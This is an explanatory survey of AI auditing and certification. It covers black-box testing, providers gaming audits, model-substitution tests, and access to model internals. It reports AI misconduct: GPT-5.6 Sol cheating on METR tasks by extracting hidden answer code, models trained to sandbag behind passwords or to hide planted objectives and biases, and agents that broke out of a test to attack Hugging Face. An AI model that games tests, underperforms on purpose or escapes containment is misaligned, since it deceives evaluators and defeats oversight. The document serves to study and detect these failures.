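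Besides the test, the auditors examine the development team's competence, how it collected the data and built the model, and how it will monitor the system in use. Schweighofer and colleagues report that their audits have found leaks between training and test data, inadequate definitions of the domain, neglected biases and a lack of controls for drift. A good test score could have hidden any of these problems. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which argues for the scheme, adds that documenting the details in a certifiable way pushes even advanced developers to their limits.

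The same paper describes the certificate as the only one on sale at the time that covered the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. TÜV AUSTRIA has an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction matters because a well-run process can still produce a bad model.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the scheme is. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that only a summary is public, so other auditors cannot use the catalogue directly to certify a model. A buyer therefore depends on what the certificate discloses. The certificate should state the domain, the performance limit, the confidence level, and how many independent cases the auditor tested, not just that the model was "tested on independent samples".

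## Searching for failures when the provider may adapt to the test

A runway detector that always misses one small airport can pass a random test. An assessor who suspects such a weakness has to search for it, using the outputs from earlier queries to choose later ones. Black-box access is enough for this search, but the results are informative only if the provider's system behaves the same way for the assessor as for everyone else.

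### Searching with queries alone

Suppose the detector reports a 98% probability that a photograph shows a runway. The assessor slightly darkens a random patch of the image and submits it again. The assessor keeps the change if the probability drops, say to 97%, and undoes it if the probability rises. After a few thousand rounds, the probability may fall below 50%, and the detector then misses a runway that any pilot would recognise.

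If the detector answers only yes or no, most small changes to the runway photograph leave the answer the same, so the assessor can't tell which changes bring the detector closer to an error. The assessor can instead start with an image that the detector rejects, such as random noise, and blend in as much of the photograph as possible while the detector still rejects it. The assessor can then make small adjustments that bring the image even closer to the photograph without changing the answer.

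Both methods need a lot of queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so measuring the effect of each one separately would take about that many queries for a single step. Searchers therefore change many pixels at once and accept a rougher idea of which changes help. (An assessor with the gradients could get all these effects from one calculation.)

A provider may also limit the number of queries. The assessor can then search for failures mostly on a substitute, a second detector trained on public runway photographs or on the real detector's answers. With full access to the substitute, the assessor can find thousands of failures without using up queries, then try each one once on the real detector. Models trained for the same task often rely on similar features of an image, so some of these failures will also occur on the real detector. But the search may miss failures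 caused by peculiarities of the real detector.

An assessor can search for leaks of private data in a similar way. Models tend to give more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so an assessor who has a patient's record can compare the model's confidence on it with its confidence on similar records from outside the training set. If the model returns only a label, the assessor can measure how much the record has to change before the label changes, since memorised records often need larger changes.

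One confident answer proves little, because some records are easy to classify. The assessor needs a batch of records known to be in the training set and another known to be outside it, and has to tell them apart better than chance. Sorting 1,000 of each with 60% accuracy would be very strong evidence of a leak, even though 40% of the guesses would be wrong. The provider usually has to supply the batch from the training set.

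### What a failed search shows

If a component misreads a photograph and everyone agrees on the right answer, the failure is proven, because anyone can submit the photograph again and see the error. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor has to witness misconduct to prove it, but would have to try every possible input to prove that there is none. If a search finds no failures, the assessor has learned only that this search, with this number of queries, found none.

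The zero-failure rule can apply to a search as a whole, but not to the individual images in it, because the assessor did not draw them at random. Suppose the assessor picks 299 landings at random, attacks each one with 5,000 queries, and never succeeds. This shows with 95% confidence that the same attack would work on fewer than 1% of landings. A better attack, or the same one with 50,000 queries, might work on all of them. The certificate should therefore state the attack used, the query budget, and how far the assessor was allowed to alter an image.

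Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no efficient test will find.

### Providers that change their answers during an audit

In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used when searching its public advertisement library for scams, and had repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements they found. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how easily a company can clean up only what an auditor will see.

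Much of the research on manipulated audits concerns fairness, and in particular demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get a favourable answer. Suppose a bank passes if its approval rates for two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points, but its model has a gap of 6. The auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group. Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers that the bank must falsify:

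m ≥ (|gap| − limit) × size of the smaller group

Here that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers out of 400.

The auditor cannot detect this from the answers, because an honest bank with a slightly fairer model could have given the same ones. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor with only one audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The audit then establishes that the interface complies, which may be weak evidence about the service that customers use.

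To catch the bank, the auditor needs some answers from elsewhere, for instance from applications sent through the ordinary website beforehand. If the auditor hides k of these among n queries, and the bank falsifies m answers, the chance of catching it is:

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

The factor q is the probability that the bank fails to recognise a given check. The method is much better at exposing large deceptions than small ones. With 20 checks that the bank cannot recognise, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting the deception if the bank falsifies two answers, and a 79% chance if it falsifies 30, as it would have to do to hide a gap of 20 points.

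Sometimes the auditor cannot get the answers that ordinary users get but knows what many of the right answers should be. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who has a private set of labelled examples and becomes suspicious if the provider makes more errors than a good model should. The examples must stay private because a provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always give a plausible set of answers that also looks fair.

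Even with a private set, the check catches nothing if the labels are themselves perfectly equal between the groups, because falsifying answers to look fair then takes them no further from the labels. The researchers also tested the idea on census records and photographs of celebrities, falsifying the answers with methods designed to make models fairer. Providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit to as many as 5,000 examples left no room for concealment when the task was to recognise a smile, but not in the other settings they plotted. Good models rarely misjudge a smile, so a few extra errors are noticeable, whereas false answers on harder tasks look like ordinary mistakes.

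Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the bank which answers the auditor examines. The bank must answer a much longer list, say 8,000 applications, and send a digest that fixes its answers. The auditor then fetches 400 of them by private information retrieval, an encrypted lookup that conceals the selection. The bank can no longer adjust two answers and be sure of passing. If half the applicants get loans, the gap in a random 400 typically differs from the gap in the full list by about 5 points. The bank therefore has to falsify enough answers to leave a margin, and each additional false answer raises the chance that the auditor's checks will catch one.

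This seems a practical improvement, because the bank doesn't have to change its model and the encryption adds little computation. But it doesn't remove the need for independent answers, because the bank could run the whole list through a separate, fairer model and the retrieval step would not reveal the switch.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer honestly and then replace the model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced a requirement called manipulation-proofness to deal with this. The paper assumes that the new model matches the old one's answers on every audited input, since the auditor could repeat those queries, but may differ on any other input. The audit has to ensure that no such replacement could have a very different fairness gap from the original model.

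Success depends on what the auditor knows about the type of model. A simple model has few ways to change its other answers while keeping the audited ones fixed, so well-chosen queries can pin it down. If the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the 2024 paper by Godinot and colleagues proves that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. The range of gaps that remain possible has this width:

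2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited)

Before the audit, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Auditing a tenth of each group reduces the width only to 1.8. In the experiments, linear models left little room for manipulation on the larger data sets, while flexible models left a range close to the maximum width of 2 on two of the three data sets.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company with unlimited freedom could add. Suppose a bank approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 points. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 rejected men and rejecting the 250 approved women, 450 changes in all. If the auditor can check B people, the possible increase is at least:

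(450 − B) / 500

Even if the auditor uses every check on those 450 people, the gap could still grow by 70 points with 100 checks and by 10 points with 400. Few banks would want to make such absurd decisions, and real models in the experiments had less freedom than the formula allows. But the calculation shows that the audit alone rules out little unless the auditor checks a large share of the population.

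A commitment to the weights that customers can verify would let them detect the replacement, so it would help more here than extra queries. It would not show whether the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits in which several parties pool their results and one of them colludes with the provider. A cryptographic proof can show that the parties combined their results correctly, but not that the colluding auditor reported the model's real answers.

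### Testing whether the certified model is still in use

Customers often use a language model through a company that runs it for them. The company can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights less precisely) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If customers can't get a proof of the model's identity, they can only compare the answers they receive with those of the certified model.

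Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, then counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. The test statistic is:

D = similarity within reference answers + similarity within service answers − 2 × similarity between the two

If reference answers match each other at 12 positions on average, service answers match each other at 14, and mixed pairs match at 11, then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. Identical models should give a D of about zero. To see whether a D of 4 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the reference and service groups many times and recalculates D each time. If nobody outside the provider can run the model, answers saved at the time of certification can serve as the reference.

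With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that it can recognise the text later. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged 11, and some differed from Meta's published weights as much as a different model would. A flag does not prove deceit, because a service might have implemented a setting wrongly.

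A provider that replaces only some of the answers is harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the same test detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. With smaller models, the test detected fewer than 20% of cases even when the quantised version supplied every answer, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result.

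Other checks did no better. Classifiers trained to tell original from quantised models by their writing were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking the model its name fails if the provider instructs it to give a different one. A provider can also easily evade standard benchmarks by recognising the published questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Token probabilities reveal more, but they vary somewhat between computers, and the provider can stop supplying them.

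Substitution is also harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings. One may add its own instructions to each prompt, and another may penalise repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two existing tests to tolerate such differences. One was Gao and colleagues' test, and the other, which *DiFR* describes, compares a single answer to each prompt with about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, neither test caught any substitution.

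The company's own test measures how surprising each answer is to the certified model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, s is its surprise, which is higher when the model assigns the token a lower probability. H is the average surprise expected at that point under the model's probabilities, and σ² is the variance. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces a few answers with very high scores. The test first adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to bring the scores as close to zero overall as possible. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would explain.

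These are the detection rates for 200 requests with 10% of the answers replaced:

| Certified model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
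| Gemma-4-31B | Related model that is cheaper to run | 89% | 100% |

The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. That is low for one audit, but weekly audits at that rate would almost certainly flag an honest provider at least once a year, so a laboratory would need to confirm each flag with a new sample. The 0% detection rate for an older release of the same model is more worrying, because an older release is a very plausible substitute and doubling the requests to 400 did not help. The test also requires the certified model's weights, and the company has an interest in the test's success.

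Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt about ten times, a pattern that a dishonest provider could learn to recognise. The newer test sends each prompt only once, so its prompts are easier to hide among ordinary requests.

### Three scores for one model

Even if the provider serves the right model, the assessor has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

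| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures robust. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could get a different figure from the same model.

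How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim being certified. A buyer who wants a reliable programmer should count cheating as failure, because the model did not do the work. That rule is less suitable for certifying that a model cannot do something dangerous. A model that cheated might have been able to complete the task properly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. The authority should set the rule before testing and require the laboratory to report how many runs involved cheating.

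Models that can tell a test from ordinary use create a further difficulty, because good behaviour in the test may not continue afterwards.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so the provider supplied part of the evidence. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

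## What access to the model's internals adds

An assessor who can only send queries can count a model's errors and search for more, but can't see what produced them. An assessor with access to the model's internals can also calculate which inputs will cause an error, retrain a copy, and examine the values that pass between the network's layers. These procedures need different kinds of access, and providers grant some kinds much more readily than others.

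### What each level makes possible

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows. The table follows their list and adds invented findings about a runway detector to show the sort of result each might give.

| The assessor gets | New procedures | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Test sets, hand-made attacks, attacks borrowed from a substitute model | The detector missed 3 runways in 1,000 |
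| Output probabilities | Searches guided by small changes in probability | Darkening one corner makes "runway" less likely |
| Gradients | Attacks calculated directly | A faint pattern across the image hides the runway |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on internal values, study of internal features | One group of neurons responds to painted runway numbers |
| Fine-tuning | Retraining a copy to bring out hidden abilities | Ten snowy photographs correct most errors in snow |
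| Development records | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests | All the snow images came from one airport |

Gradients make attacks much cheaper. Suppose the detector gives a photograph a 98% probability of showing a runway. The odds are 49 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds, s, is about 3.9. The gradient shows how quickly s rises as each of the 150,528 numbers in the image increases. To hide the runway, the assessor moves every number a small step ε in the direction that lowers s:

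x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of s)

Suppose each of the photograph's 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers s, and the slopes average 0.003 in size. If the slopes stay roughly the same over this step, s falls by 150,528 × 0.003 × 0.01, or about 4.5, and the probability drops from 98% to 35%. Few people would notice any change in the photograph. A search that relies on queries alone might need thousands of them to produce the same drop.

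Language models are harder to attack this way because a word can't change by 1%. The assessor instead uses the gradient to pick promising substitutions and then tries them. Gradient-based methods often produce gibberish prompts that no human tester would think of, while black-box methods tend to find natural-sounding ones, so each finds failures that the other misses. Attacks calculated on a substitute model also work on language models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers used an open model to calculate several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

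An assessor who has the weights can also attack the activations directly, without changing the input. This can expose a trigger phrase that nobody would guess, because the assessor only has to find the internal state that the phrase produces. But the assessor may also create a state that no real input could produce, so a failure under such an attack isn't necessarily evidence of a fault that could occur in use. Withstanding these attacks is still a reason for more confidence in the model.

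Evaluators can fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. This test is especially relevant if customers can fine-tune the model themselves or if someone might steal the weights.

Development records mainly save time and show the assessor where to look. Finding settings that make fine-tuning work can take weeks, and the developer has already done it. Records also show the system's components. If a chatbot refuses a forbidden request, an assessor who can only query it can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

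### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. They add that query results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They also argue that a list of wrong answers is little help in working out how to correct them.

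Randomly sampled queries can support a claim about a model's failure rate, but they can't show that it never fails. For a large model, reading the internals can't currently show this either. Casper and colleagues hope that thoroughly understanding a model's computation would let assessors predict its behaviour over broad classes of inputs. They cite thorough studies of how networks do simple tasks, and describe extending this work to larger problems as an open challenge.

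One proposed test concerns sycophancy, a language model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An assessor tries to train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal. If this proves impossible, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The reasoning is sound, but a language model that has just processed the user's statement will probably represent it somewhere, so the test would seldom rule out such adjustment. An assessor who did find the information would still have to check whether the model used it.

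Cen and Alur point out that a query test covers the whole system from input to output, costs less to repeat than deeper inspection, and requires less technical skill. Their claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behavior in practice is too strong, since a provider can answer an auditor differently from its customers, and some models can detect tests. Access to the weights doesn't automatically solve this, because a provider could hand over the wrong ones.

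Some audits are limited by missing data rather than by lack of access to the model. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, normally using records from its past use. The rules prohibit the auditor from inferring an applicant's race when the record lacks it. If an employer never asked applicants for their race, the auditor could not get that information from the model's weights.

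In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the auditors' size, how much of the audited model they could access, and how many queries they could make. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups in the average predictions of 1,650 simple classifiers. For the larger auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

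In another task, a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input. A bank might do this by reporting the decision on a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues measured the auditors by AUROC, the probability that an auditor finds a random false answer more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Auditors who saw only the decision stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score, before it is converted to a yes or no, raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers together raised it by about another 0.11.

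Access was therefore essential for catching this fraud, but an assessor who held the weights could rerun the query and compare answers. The experiment is more relevant to an assessor who receives activations from the provider. A determined provider might falsify those too, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing one answer.

Poor access can also leave an audit's results open to dispute. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes disputes over the methods of several algorithm audits largely to the auditors' limited access, and suggests that better access could have prevented them.

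### Teams looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) compared auditors with different access to a model in a game. The researchers gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

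The result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but it concerns one model and only one team without access. The teams with access received both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which mattered more, and a laboratory that could get only one would need to know that. The game also doesn't show how often the teams would have reported a problem in a model that had none, because it didn't include such a model.

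In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with an AI system that had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The system solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The benefit of deeper access therefore depends on how well the investigator uses it.

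The UK AI Security Institute led a harder game that included honest models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five language models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their true ability in tests. The other three were honest, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

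One of the sandbaggers, called Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. When the testers asked it to count the musical instruments in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it. The wrong answer looked like an ordinary mistake by a weak model. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a list of tools indented with two spaces instead of four.

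In the first round, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They thought each of the honest models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and they recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. One correct answer was enough to restore Cedar's ability, which exposed it. Their final score was still only two out of five, below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model. They ran out of time to train one of the honest models at all, or to train Oak on a hacking exercise.

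Analysis after the game showed that training on a single correct demonstration of the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbaggers. Training on a different test did not work reliably. The training also raised some honest models' scores, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less if the assessor is certifying that a model can't do something dangerous, because they can use the score after training, whatever caused it to rise. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging but are less confident about using it for detection.

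They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. They could not estimate a detection rate because they had only one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

Much of the difficulty of auditing a model seems to come from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses on its own models before release. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

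### Fifty-six models with planted habits

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison, on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each habit in two ways and, for each, trained models not to confess in two ways. An automated investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool, then make ten guesses at the habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

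| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Let the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Make the model write the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Write the beginning of the model's reply, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Those three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Push the model's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

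The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models that had learned their habit from documents describing it, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confessions, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

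Deeper access helped with particular habits. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 run out of 16 by chatting alone, and in 8 with a tool that picks out features in the activations, because the features related to regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 when it let the model continue raw text, using the helper's prompts. No internal tool helped to detect the bias towards Anthropic. Making the model write the user's next message worked in 14 or 15 runs, depending on how the model had learned the habit, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

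In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying knowledge of it. One of the most effective ways to reveal the secret was to start the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model finish the sentence. Examining activations also helped, but less.

These results weaken the claim that an assessor needs the weights to find a hidden behavior, but they don't show that an ordinary customer account is enough. The best techniques require control over the raw text the model receives, including the markers that show whose turn it is, and many commercial interfaces don't offer this. A laboratory should ask for this control early, since a provider can grant it without revealing the weights.

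The comparison also depends on how well the investigator uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that theirs often used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could let the model continue raw text without the helper, it never tried. A stronger investigator might make better use of the activations. The faults in these models may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind can leave clear traces in the activations. A fault that developed gradually over ordinary training could be harder to detect.

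### Explanations as evidence

A provider may offer an explanation of a model's decisions as evidence for a certificate. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a Swiss scheme, developed with the certification company CertX, that accepts such evidence. Applicants must justify their choice of explanation method and have it evaluated statistically and by human reviewers. The evaluation is important because a clear and plausible explanation can still be wrong.

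A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels that most affected an answer. The simplest kind shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. To see how it can mislead, suppose the runway score depends on two cues, the painted number and the edge lights:

score = min(1, number + lights)

If both cues have a value of 1, the score is 1. Changing either cue slightly makes no difference, so both gradients are zero and both areas are blank on the map. Yet removing both cues would reduce the score to 0. The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, but the assessor wanted to know what the detector relied on.

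An assessor can test a map by covering the highlighted areas with grey patches and checking whether the score falls more than when patches of the same size cover random areas. The comparison is needed because grey patches may lower the score by themselves. Another test is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If it looks much the same, the map mostly reflects the outlines in the photograph rather than what the network learned. Even a map that passes both tests shows only which areas the network relied on, and a detector may rely on the right area of tarmac and still wrongly identify a taxiway.

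A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. To explain why a bank's model refused a loan, an assessor might submit many slightly altered copies of the application and fit a formula to the answers, with a coefficient for each input. The assessor can then test how often the formula agrees with the model on new copies, but agreement doesn't establish why the model refused the loan. If low incomes and certain postcodes nearly always occur together, a formula based on income may agree with a model that actually uses the postcode.

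The bank can also exploit the procedure, because altered applications often look odd, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. It could use a model that detects these applications and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that adversaries can use such methods to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions. An assessor with access to the weights could look for a component that separates real applications from artificial ones.

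Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of themselves tend not to match their actual reasoning. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still be useful. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender and age. Query-only audits did better when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Such a mention is good evidence of a bias, but a model may be biased without mentioning it.

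A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Goyal and colleagues tested somewhat larger probes on four open language models that sometimes lied because their instructions told them to. Access to one hidden layer raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes that used one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for text-based classifiers that used 3,000 transcripts.

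With full access and all the data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. In one setting, where models lied by choosing a different answer after the user stated a harmful intention, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned signs of the instruction to lie instead of signs of lying.

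In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly raised suspicion about a sandbagging model, but double negatives also triggered them in an honest one. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, although using them would have improved their predictions somewhat. A certificate that relies on a probe should therefore list the kinds of lie the probe was tested on and give its false alarm rate.

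Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain a particular piece of information. A probe might read the time of day from a runway detector's activations even though the detector does not use it. To test whether the detector uses the information, the assessor can remove it from the activations and see whether the detector's answers change.

Learned features are an attempt to find meaningful parts of the activations without choosing them in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of fixed patterns d:

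h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training forces nearly all of the coefficients f to be zero for any given input. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so a pattern that responds to snowy photographs becomes the "snow" feature. The label is a guess from examples. An assessor can test it by increasing the "snow" feature on a clear day and checking whether the detector behaves as it would in snow. The weighted sum of patterns also never reproduces the activations exactly. The assessor can put the sum back into the network in their place and see how far the answers change, which shows how much the features leave out.

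The "honesty" tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison added a pattern calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest replies. This changed what the models said but did not reliably make them honest. They often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

An investigator can also find a relevant feature and fail to understand it. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator who found it then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A human engineer might have done better. For now, learned features seem more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving what a model will do.

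### Letting assessors in without losing the weights

Providers have good reason to protect their weights, since a thief could run the model without paying to train it or keeping its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk, such as giving the assessor full access to a mock version of the model and data. The assessor writes and debugs the analysis on the mock version, then the provider runs it on the real one and returns the results.

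The provider has to be careful about which results it releases, because some can reveal the model's weights. Suppose an interface returns the values that enter and leave one layer, before any further processing. If the layer simply multiplies 1,000 inputs by its weights, 1,000 suitably varied examples are enough to calculate every weight exactly. Returning a few of the weights themselves could be safer. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the provider can object to a request and someone else decides the dispute.

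Alternatively, the assessor can work on the provider's premises, in a secure room with no outside connection. Nuclear inspectors visit facilities in person, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about that posed by the provider's own employees. This seems plausible, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

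In practice, developers decide how much access outsiders get. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to internals, training data and internal test results as highly limited. Access was also limited in the investigation that followed OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

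In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation.

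Embedded evaluators could get much better access than outsiders and could watch a model develop instead of seeing it only at the end. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a few embedded evaluators may be less independent than a larger number of outside auditors with less access. A laboratory considering embedded evaluators' findings should ask who pays the evaluators, who chooses their questions, and whether they can publish a bad result without the company's consent. If they can't, the public may learn little more than the company would have told it anyway.

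### What the EU's AI Act lets an assessor see

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a notified body can request the trained model only as a last resort, and it has to give reasons. It first examines the provider's technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly through a remote connection. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself.

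This order works well for a property such as a difference in average outcomes, where the assessor can learn most of what they need from data and outputs. It works less well for a hidden behaviour, because the assessor may need the internals to find the first sign of one, and without that sign it is hard to explain why the documents and tests are insufficient.

Providers can assess many high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. Biometric systems such as face recognition need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards, in which case it can choose to assess the system itself. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the existing approval procedure for the product, and any notified body involved gets similar powers to examine the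 AI. General-purpose models follow a separate route, in which the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model and request access to it through an interface or to its source code.

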